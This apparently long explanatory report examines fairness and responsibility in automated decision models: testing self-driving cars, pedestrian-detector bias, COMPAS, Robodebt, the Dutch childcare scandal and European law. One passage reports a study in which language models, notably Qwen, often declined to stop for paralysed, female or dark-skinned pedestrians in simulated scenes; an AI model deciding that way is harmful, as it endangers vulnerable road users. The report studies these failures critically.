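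Comparing a model's choices with the public's is more useful for detecting problems than for setting a training goal. A model that preferred pets to people would clearly need investigation. But training a model to match the average answer as closely as possible would teach it people's prejudices along with their considered judgements.

### Testing values from the outside

A regulator could estimate a learned model's values from what the car does, since it cannot read them directly. In a simulated version of the kerb example, testers could vary how likely the pedestrian is to step out. If the car brakes only when the chance is above 4%, it behaves as if w were 25, because 0.04 × 25 = 1. If it brakes only above 10% in the rain, it behaves as if w were 10. The testers might not know whether the model detects pedestrians poorly in the rain or learned from drivers who took more risks. Either way,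 the pedestrian is in more danger, and the regulator could require the car to brake at a lower threshold in all weathers.

Testers could also change one feature of the pedestrian at a time and measure how much room the car leaves. This would test the car's driving rather than collect answers to hypothetical dilemmas, as the Moral Machine did.

Tesla has published large-scale road tests to support its requests for exemptions from European rules. Tesla's *Article 39* reports more than 230,000 encounters with traffic lights, roundabouts, crossings and similar features in six European cities. The company's driver-assistance system passed over 99% of them, with no safety-critical events. If the encounters were independent and typical, there is 95% confidence that such events happen less than once in about 77,000 encounters. But a pass rate just above 99% would still allow nearly 2,300 failures,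 and their significance depends on what went wrong. Testing whether the system handles each feature properly also reveals little about whom it puts at risk when safety conflicts with making progress.

Those conflicts are easier to stage in simulation, if the simulated traffic reacts to the car. Waymo says replayed recordings are inadequate because the other vehicles do not react. Traffic in its own simulator does, but Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model, so all three may have the same flaws. A regulator would need scenarios from an independent source, and would have to keep some secret so that companies could not train for the test. It should also test the small model that runs in the car, because a large teacher model may behave differently.

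Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) argues for regulation based on a safety case, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announces its criteria for deciding when a system is ready. A safety case can include independent tests, but if the company chooses all the evidence, it may leave out the situations where its cars do worst.

No set of tests can cover every street, so regulators would need to add new scenarios after incidents. Tesla already replays old failures with new software. In one case, a car had passed too close to a pedestrian, and in the replay the newer network moved aside much earlier. A regulator could turn the Austin school bus incidents into scenarios that companies must pass before they release an update.

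## Do decision models treat some people worse than others?

German law forbids self-driving cars from using personal characteristics to decide whom to protect in an unavoidable crash. A car can obey that rule and still put some people in more danger than others, for example if its cameras miss children more often than adults. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it may go unnoticed until someone counts the errors for each group separately. Researchers have made such counts for pedestrian detectors, a model that predicts crime and one that allocates medical care.

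### How a car can miss some people more often

Some of the difference comes from the sensors. A camera depends on reflected light, so at night it is less reliable at detecting people who look much like the background. Lidar emits its own light, in laser pulses that it uses to measure distances.

Training data matter too, because a network learns best what appears most often in them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users* (Katare, Noguero and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors did worse on kinds of road user that were rare in a standard collection of driving scenes. Training one model on more of the rare examples and penalising its mistakes on them more heavily raised its score for locating road users from 71.3% to 75.6%. Cyclists are scarce in such collections, and people with impaired mobility are scarcer still. In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, the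 American disability-rights group DREDF is most concerned about sensors that rely on algorithms.

An overall test score can then hide the problem. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children in pictures taken from cars. Missing all of the children instead of none would raise a detector's overall miss rate by only about three percentage points.

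### Skin tone, age and darkness

The claim that self-driving cars are worse at detecting dark-skinned people comes mainly from two studies of camera software. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detectors on pictures of American streets and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false alarms. The detectors averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones when the box they drew had to match the person's position closely. With a looser match, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well, but located darker-skinned people less exactly.

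Even the larger gap is uncertain. The test pictures included only 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers calculated that a detector's score for that group could be off by as much as 17 percentage points. The training pictures contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. When the researchers gave errors on darker-skinned people more weight in training, both groups' scores rose slightly and the gap narrowed a little.

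The first version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that eight detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. In the later journal version, the detectors missed 29.71% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 30.15% of light-skinned ones. The old figure continued to circulate after the correction. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* checked a claim in *The Atlantic* that self-driving cars detect people of colour less well, and found no support for it except that first version and the 2019 study.

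The published averages for all eight detectors are:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The gap between children and adults is large, and it was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and picture collection. Children are smaller, so they take up less of the picture. The night figure is based on only about 70 children. The gap between men and women at night is harder to interpret. According to The Argument, it may well be a chance result, because the study ran many tests. Six of the eight detectors had a significant gap, but they all saw the same pictures, so a few difficult pictures could have affected every detector.

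A detector with a smaller gap between adults and children can still be less safe for both. Faster R-CNN, one of the eight detectors, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, while PRNet missed 45% and 61%. Faster R-CNN has the wider gap, whether measured as a difference or a ratio, but a child would be much safer in front of a car that used it.

### What the newest tests find

Recent evidence gives little support to the claim that detectors do worse on darker skin. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) checked a popular detector, YOLO11, before using it to label pictures from the web. The detector did slightly better on darker skin, and groups differed by only about one percentage point. However, those pictures did not come from cars.

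Other differences concern traits that no discrimination law mentions. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight or who were side-on to the camera. People waiting at a kerb usually have their legs together, and people crossing the road are side-on to approaching cars. Hiding a person's left ankle raised one detector's miss rate by 29 percentage points, but Cascade R-CNN's by only 6. Cascade R-CNN also missed the fewest people overall and had the smallest biases.

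Clothing can make a much bigger difference. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring association AAA tested four cars on a track as they approached a dummy at 40 km/h. At night, the cars avoided the dummy 60% of the time, whereas none of the cars in AAA's 2019 tests had avoided it. High-visibility clothing, which road workers wear because they work near traffic, helped some cars at night but made another fail to detect the dummy at all. In a similar test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. According to *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025), the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all when the dummy wore reflective clothing.

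These braking systems assist a human driver, and the other tests used camera software alone. Waymo responded to the 2023 study by saying that its cars use more than camera images, according to Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*. Skin colour should not affect lidar or radar, though a child is a smaller target for them too. The Argument points out that human drivers also find children harder to see, so the cars should be compared with human drivers. Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians overall than human drivers do, but the company's figures do not separate pedestrians by age or race, so they cannot show whether every group is safer.

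### Whom a model stops for

A car that has detected a pedestrian must still decide whether to give way, and a model that learned from people might share the Portland drivers' reluctance to stop for black pedestrians. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, using general-purpose models of the kind some researchers want to put in cars. They prepared 3,157 written street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a detail such as the pedestrian's sex or disability, changed nothing else, and asked each model whether the car should stop.

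Qwen-3, a small Chinese language model, stopped in 92% of scenes that gave no gender and 61% of those with a female pedestrian. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of them, and for at least 99.6% of people with any other disability tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and its few statistically significant differences between groups were as small as half a percentage point. The models may have predicted that a paralysed person would not step into the road, although the pedestrian in every scene intended to cross.

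Bias is harder to test with pictures, because researchers cannot easily photograph two people in exactly the same scene. Yoldas and colleagues therefore asked each model to guess the pedestrian's traits and compared its decisions for the groups it had guessed. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it labelled "fair white" and for none of those it labelled as having dark skin. This is weaker evidence, because the scenes differed in other ways and the guesses may have been wrong. Even a 7% rate would make the model unfit to drive, since these pedestrians needed it to stop. GPT-4o could not be tested for discrimination this way because it refused to guess people's traits, a safeguard against profiling.

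One proposal is to remove personal details before a model makes its decision. That makes sense for sex or religion, but not for every disability. A car should take more care near a blind pedestrian, who cannot see it coming.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a scoring model that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from records. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, did not publish how it calculated the scores.

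In Broward County, Florida, the COMPAS recidivism algorithm's errors tended to harm black defendants and favour white ones. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants there with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had put 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants in its higher-risk categories. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

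Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own data supported this fairly well. Among defendants with higher-risk ratings, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Later researchers found faults in ProPublica's work, but these do not explain the gap in error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its main data set, which made reoffending look more common than it was but did not affect the false positive rates. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* disputes some of ProPublica's claims about what the secret formula contains. It also warns that many scores may be based on miscalculations, which can add years to people's time in prison.

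### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two findings fit together in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV be the share of the model's flags that are correct, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the model misses. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then

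FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose that 70% of a model's flags are correct in two groups of 1,000 people, and that it misses 30% of reoffenders in each. (The numbers are invented.)

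| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the group with the higher base rate, which is the kind of gap ProPublica criticised. The model could lower that group's false positive rate to 7.5% with 70% of its flags still correct, but it would then miss 82.5% of the group's reoffenders.

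In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose the same share of the defendants COMPAS flagged as high risk had reoffended in both groups, and COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in each. The difference in reoffending alone would then have made the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders flagged as high risk, 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. Setting a different threshold for each group could have changed the error rates, but some people with the same score would then have been treated differently because of their race.

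One might hope to avoid the conflict by giving judges the score itself, with no threshold. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan ruled this out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for non-reoffenders:** their average score, x, is the same in both groups.
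- **Balance for reoffenders:** their average score, y, is the same in both groups.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

With a base rate of 50%, this means x = 1 − y, and with a base rate of 20%, x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model predicts perfectly. No imperfect model can meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal.

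This conflict doesn't arise for pedestrian detectors, because everyone in the comparison is a pedestrian and false alarms, such as a shadow mistaken for a person, can't be sorted by age or skin tone. A carmaker whose software misses children more often than it misses adults therefore can't use these proofs to justify the gap.

### A model that predicted cost

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a model that helped an American hospital choose patients for extra care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias, because the quantity the model learns to predict is a poor substitute for the one that matters. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients. A black patient therefore had to be sicker than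 a white patient to get the same score.

Correcting the problem would have raised black patients' share of the people selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so banning racial data would not have fixed the problem and testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that the researchers later developed a corrected version that was both fairer and more accurate.

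COMPAS has a similar weakness. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher recorded rate of offending even if they offend no more often than other people.

### Which inequality is wrongful?

Some inequalities are mathematically unavoidable, but mathematics alone can't determine which of them are unfair to anyone. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness, though not proof. A model that often flags innocent people in one group and often fails to flag guilty people in another may be giving less weight to the first group's interests.

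Brian Hedden replied in 2021 that unequal error rates need not be unfair. He imagined people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses only the labels to flag everyone whose coin will probably land heads. Suppose that in room A, 80 people hold coins with a 75% chance of heads and 20 hold coins with a 25% chance, while in room B the numbers are reversed. In both rooms, 75% of the flags should be correct. But among people whose coins land tails, the predictor will have wrongly flagged about 57% in room A and 8% in room B. No one seems to have grounds for complaint, since the predictor used the best possible evidence and ignored which room people were in.

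Hedden's example is a strong argument against the view that fairness requires equal error rates. It is weaker as a defence of COMPAS, because nobody in the two rooms got a worse coin through injustice, and the labels in the example are accurate, unlike arrest records.

Fabian Beigang proposed in 2023 that the statistical tests should compare only people who are alike in every relevant respect apart from group membership. Matched groups have the same base rate, so the conflict disappears. But somebody must decide which respects are relevant. If previous arrests count as relevant, the comparison hides any effect of unequal policing.

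Others judge a model by its effects on people. Benjamin Eidelson argued in 2021 that the main danger of predictive models is that they entrench patterns of inequality between social groups, even when each prediction is reasonable. The consequences of a flag therefore matter. A false positive from COMPAS may keep someone in jail, while a false positive from the hospital's model gives a patient help she did not strictly need. Having many false positives harms a group in the first case and benefits it in the second, so error rates alone cannot show whether a model treats a group worse.

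Equality of outcomes is not enough either, because a company could achieve it by making its product worse for everybody. PRNet has a narrower gap between children and adults than Faster R-CNN does, but it is worse at detecting children. A child's strongest complaint is that the car misses her when it could have detected her, and this would be true even if it missed adults just as often. Defendants can make a similar complaint. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates how well a tool as accurate as COMPAS would predict rare violence. If 3% of defendants would commit a violent offence before trial, only 12% of those the tool flagged would do so, and a court would have to detain 8.5 people to prevent one offence. Detaining people on such evidence would be unfair even if the errors were shared equally between races.

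Hellman has also defended a duty not to compound injustice, under which a decision can be wrong because it builds on an earlier injustice. If black patients cost less because hospitals once turned them away, a model that offers them less care because their costs are low compounds that injustice. The 2026 paper suggests how this could happen with COMPAS. Black defendants in its data had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, but 2.9 times the false positive rate for violent crime, 14.2% against 4.9%. A defendant is flagged only when several factors add up, so a moderate difference in factors can produce a much larger difference in flags. If heavier policing caused some of the extra factors, the model would magnify its effect. The paper presents these figures as an illustration and does not establish how much of the difference policing caused.

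Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. Two patients may be equally sick and equally poor, one because of discrimination and the other because of bad luck, and it is not obvious that a model wrongs only the first by passing over both. The duty to avoid compounding injustice also hardly applies to children, whom detectors miss because they are small. Still, it takes account of past injustice, which a comparison of error rates leaves out, and it gives a court a reason to care about how it uses a score. A high score does not harm defendants from heavily policed districts if the court responds with a reminder of their court date or a lift to the hearing, but detaining them because of it adds to the harm the policing has already done.

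## Is it wrong to leave such decisions to a machine?

Some philosophers would object to letting a model decide whether to detain a defendant or whom a car should endanger, even if it made fewer mistakes than the officials or drivers it replaced and treated no group worse than another. They object to the delegation itself, so better data and more testing cannot satisfy them.

### Acting for the right reasons

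The best-known version of this objection concerns weapons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that there is something wrong with letting a weapon choose its own targets, even if it chooses as well as a good soldier would. They imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and enlists to kill its members, but attacks only legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, although he breaks no rule. They would feel a similar unease about sending a sociopath who is unmoved by killing. An autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, because it may do what morality requires but never does it for moral reasons.

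They accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) compares a soldier who picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would carry out 150 more wrongful ones, so preferring the soldier would require caring a great deal about a soldier's reasons.

Real soldiers also act for bad reasons. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (Young, 2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right reason but may not. On this view, the importance of acting for the right reasons favours human soldiers only if they are ideal. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) also rejects the argument of Purves and colleagues as unsound.

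Another reply is that the reasons of the machine's builders may be enough. If an engineer gives collisions a high weight because pedestrians' lives matter, a car that brakes for the woman at the kerb is carrying out a decision that someone made for a good reason. This reply is convincing when the engineer foresaw that kind of case, but less so when a network learned its behaviour from recordings, since nobody may have considered that behaviour.

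Purves and colleagues hoped that their objection would not also rule out self-driving cars, and it does seem much weaker there. Nobody sends a car out to kill, and human drivers mostly slow down at crossings out of habit. If a car stops for a pedestrian, she has little reason to mind that it doesn't care about her.

### Judgement that does not fit into rules

Purves and colleagues also argue that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could write that judgement down as rules, and that this is impossible. They draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would arise in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". For example, a rule that stops welfare payments to anyone who misses two appointments would soon need an exception for people in hospital, then one for people caring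 for a dying parent, and the list of exceptions would never be complete.

*Should we stop killer robots* argues that a machine can infer principles from many sample cases. It therefore doesn't need a complete list of rules, but it may still misjudge unusual cases. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of ordinary missed appointments may make no allowance for someone who missed one because a parent was dying.

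Officials also follow rules, often for good reason. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, explains that people can plan their lives around the law only if officials apply the law that was announced. Human judges fall short of this when they are tired or prejudiced, or when their football team has just lost. Tasioulas doubts that AI would apply the law more faithfully, but the comparison shows that discretion harms some people too, because an official who can make exceptions for sympathetic claimants can also refuse them to people he dislikes.

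### Harm planned in advance

A driver who swerves to miss a deer and kills a family in the oncoming lane will probably not be prosecuted, because he had no time to think. Lin (2016) points out in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that programmers don't have this excuse, because they decide months ahead. He thinks a formula for hitting one kind of vehicle rather than another looks very much like a targeting algorithm. In a radio interview, *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, he called this "pre-scripting the accident".

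The German ethics commission distinguished between excusing a choice made in an emergency and programming that choice in advance. But forethought makes people more responsible for a choice without making the choice worse. A company that has months to decide how its cars should behave in a crash can consult the public, test the result and correct mistakes, none of which a startled driver can do.

Lin's distinction is also harder to apply when cars learn from data. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives*, he contrasts values that programmers choose deliberately with behaviour that a car learns for itself, without such forethought. If the lack of forethought excused a company, it could avoid blame by not checking what its network had learned. A company that knows its cars will sometimes crash and chooses not to find out how they will react has also made a decision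 in advance.

### Who is owed a hearing?

Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, hurrying from patient to patient and prescribing without listening or explaining. The other treats free people. He questions the patient, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but most people would want the second doctor, and not only because he is more likely to be right.

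Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* applies a similar idea to judges, doctors and insurers. When someone receives a life sentence or learns that nobody will pay for a life-saving treatment, she argues, they deserve a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life. This holds even if human experts would agree with the machine. Without such a person, the decision fails to show the respect that people owe one another. Handing over the decision also harms those who do so, because they lose practice in taking responsibility for others. She wants the public to choose which decisions should carry a right to a human decision-maker.

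In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas says that a human judge can answer for a decision and has a reciprocal relationship with the person judged. Many people value trial by jury even if a legal expert would reach better verdicts.

Tasioulas summarises the opposite view, held by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would accept AI judges if their written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did. Volokh's motto is "consider the output, not the method." Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of courts, also thinks it is a fallacy to assume that machines must copy human methods to do human work.

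For many decisions, it is right to judge only the output. A patient waiting for a scan result wants it to be accurate, and may not care who or what read the scan. But a hearing also affects the output, because the person at the centre of a case often knows something that is not in the file, and a model can use only what reaches it as data. Volokh's panel would not notice the omission either, since the persuasive opinion it read would be based on the same incomplete file.

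The claim to a hearing hardly applies to a car, because it has about a second to act. This is partly why Susienka sets cars aside. Pedestrians can have a say only beforehand, when lawmakers set the rules, or afterwards, when somebody investigates.

### Should machines reason about morality at all?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that if machines lack moral judgement, engineers should not try to give them any. They mean machines that would reason about right and wrong without a person's help, roughly what Moor calls explicit ethical agents.

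Supporters of machines that make moral decisions say they are inevitable because robots already work in hospitals and on roads. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home, for example, needs training, but nobody expects it to reason ethically. Similarly, Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its findings to an operator, who decides what to do.

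Supporters also say that moral reasoning in machines would prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people have always made dangerous machines safer with guards and sensors, or by restricting where they operate. They doubt that machines could become better moral reasoners than people, because there is no agreed standard for judging this. Even if machines did become better, people who relied on them might lose their own moral skill. They recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and would call such products "safe robots" instead.

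The warning against calling a car's planner "ethical" is useful, because a buyer might well expect too much from such a car. But safety cannot replace ethics when a car passes a cyclist, because moving out makes the cyclist safer and the passenger less safe. How to divide that risk is a moral question that somebody has to answer, but an engineer or a legislator can do so, and the car needs no moral reasoning of its own.

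### What people accept

Many people share the philosophers' unease. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported a series of online experiments with Americans and Canadians. Most of the experiments had about 240 participants. Half the participants read about a human decision-maker and half about a machine, and they rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to decide.

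| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants preferred the human even when the surgery succeeded, so they were not simply reacting to bad results. They thought the machines had little ability to think and almost none to feel, and these beliefs statistically explained much of this preference.

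Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion. Giving the computer an expressive voice and a claim to emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable. Limiting it to advice worked better. Of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and only 4 wanted the computer alone.

Accuracy mattered most when people could compare a doctor and a computer directly. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. The other 28% still chose the doctor, who failed five times as often. But when participants rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. Much of the aversion to machines may therefore come from not seeing the alternative.

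The experiments tested only moral decisions, so they cannot show that people object specifically to machines making moral decisions. Participants also judged other people's cases rather than their own.

Later results are mixed. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a dilemma used by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, in which a chief physician orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. In the published experiments, people were less accepting of a robot that obeyed the order than of a human nurse who did, but they preferred both to respect the patient's wishes. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 958 Dutch adults and found that they often rated automated decisions in health, justice and the media as equal to or better than those of human experts. The aversion seems to depend on the decision, the country and how researchers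 ask about it.

### Robodebt

Two scandals show what can happen when people cannot get a proper hearing. From 2015, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, so the software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing. The government would then demand money back unless she could prove what she had actually earned in each fortnight, sometimes with payslips several years old.

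The law based entitlement on what people had actually earned in each fortnight. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging did not comply with this law. The proposal to cabinet the following year did not disclose this. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from families who had lost relatives to suicide. The federal court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

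Very little of this was the model's fault, since it only did a division that officials had chosen. Training the model or testing it for bias would not have made the result lawful. But automation made the wrong much larger. Staff had previously examined discrepancies themselves and used averaging far less. The scheme removed most of that checking and left benefit recipients to disprove the debt. A caseworker could have settled the woman's case quickly by asking when she had lost her job.

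### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials took part at every stage, and the outcome was just as bad. The tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of wrongly claiming childcare benefit, and many had to repay everything they had received. For example, a family that received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid its own €500 share of the costs might owe the full €10,000 (these figures are invented). Officials labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and therefore refused them a manageable repayment plan.

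A parliamentary committee published its investigation, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The committee blamed ministers and the tax authority, as well as parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing reading of it for years. The government resigned the next month.

The tax authority also used a model that learned to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's indicators included whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which was unlawful and discriminatory. According to a 2021 Amnesty International investigation, the official reviewing a high-scoring application did not learn why the score was high.

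The model is therefore more to blame than Robodebt's software was, because it helped to single out people without Dutch citizenship, but it did not set the penalty. Officials suspected other parents without using a score, because they were investigating the parents' childminding agency. A perfectly fair model would have spread the accusations more evenly, but the law would still have ruined families over small mistakes. The case also suggests that human decisions don't guarantee respect, since parents wrote letters and went to court for years before anyone in authority listened.

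### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that some call this the "Kafka provision". The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but even then the person must have safeguards. For example, a bank that automatically refuses loans on its website could let customers phone and ask a person to reconsider.

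The word "solely" limits this right. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the right covers very few decisions, because it excludes any decision that involves human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice widened its scope in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then refused, and it argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, even though the agency could explain it and the lender could not.

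In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh its interest against hers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the test as whether the account lets the person check and contest the decision. It adds that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions.

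In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states must both agree to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) still describes the original right.

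### A reviewer who nearly always agrees

Many organisations meet these rules by having a person approve each decision. Under European regulators' guidance, this person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and token approval does not count. The test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is similarly whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

A reviewer who rarely disagrees with a model may still be checking its decisions carefully, because the model may rarely be wrong. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and the reviewer overturns 20. If all 20 were wrong refusals, she has caught 40% of the model's mistakes. If she picked the 20 at random, she would catch one mistake on average. She disagrees 2% of the time in both cases, so an organisation that reports only this figure reveals almost nothing about the quality of her work.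 It could learn more by secretly adding some refusals it knows to be wrong and counting how many she overturns.

Even a careful reviewer may not satisfy the philosophers. If she approves a refusal because the score is high, the score is still the reason for the refusal, so Purves and colleagues' objection remains. She can meet the demand for a hearing if she knows why the model flagged the applicant, has time to listen and can act on what she hears. The Dutch officials lacked at least the first of these. She must also be able to question the rule itself. Robodebt's software divided the woman's income correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the division would have approved the debt.

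## Who is responsible for the harm a decision model does?

When an official approves a model's mistake, the person it harms knows whom to blame. A driverless car that injures somebody has nobody on board who approved its decision. The passenger was not driving, the engineers may not have foreseen the situation, and the car cannot feel guilt or be imprisoned. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed, and they call this a responsibility gap.

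### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name in 2004. One of his examples is a Mars rover that learns from experience which kinds of ground are easy to cross, then falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound, and that the rover relied on pictures it had taken after landing. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Together, their arguments have three premises:

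- **Blame needs control.** People deserve blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and had a real chance to prevent it.
- **Learning removes control.** The people who make or use a learning machine cannot foresee or prevent everything it does.
- **Machines cannot take the blame.** Punishing a machine makes no sense, so it cannot be morally responsible.

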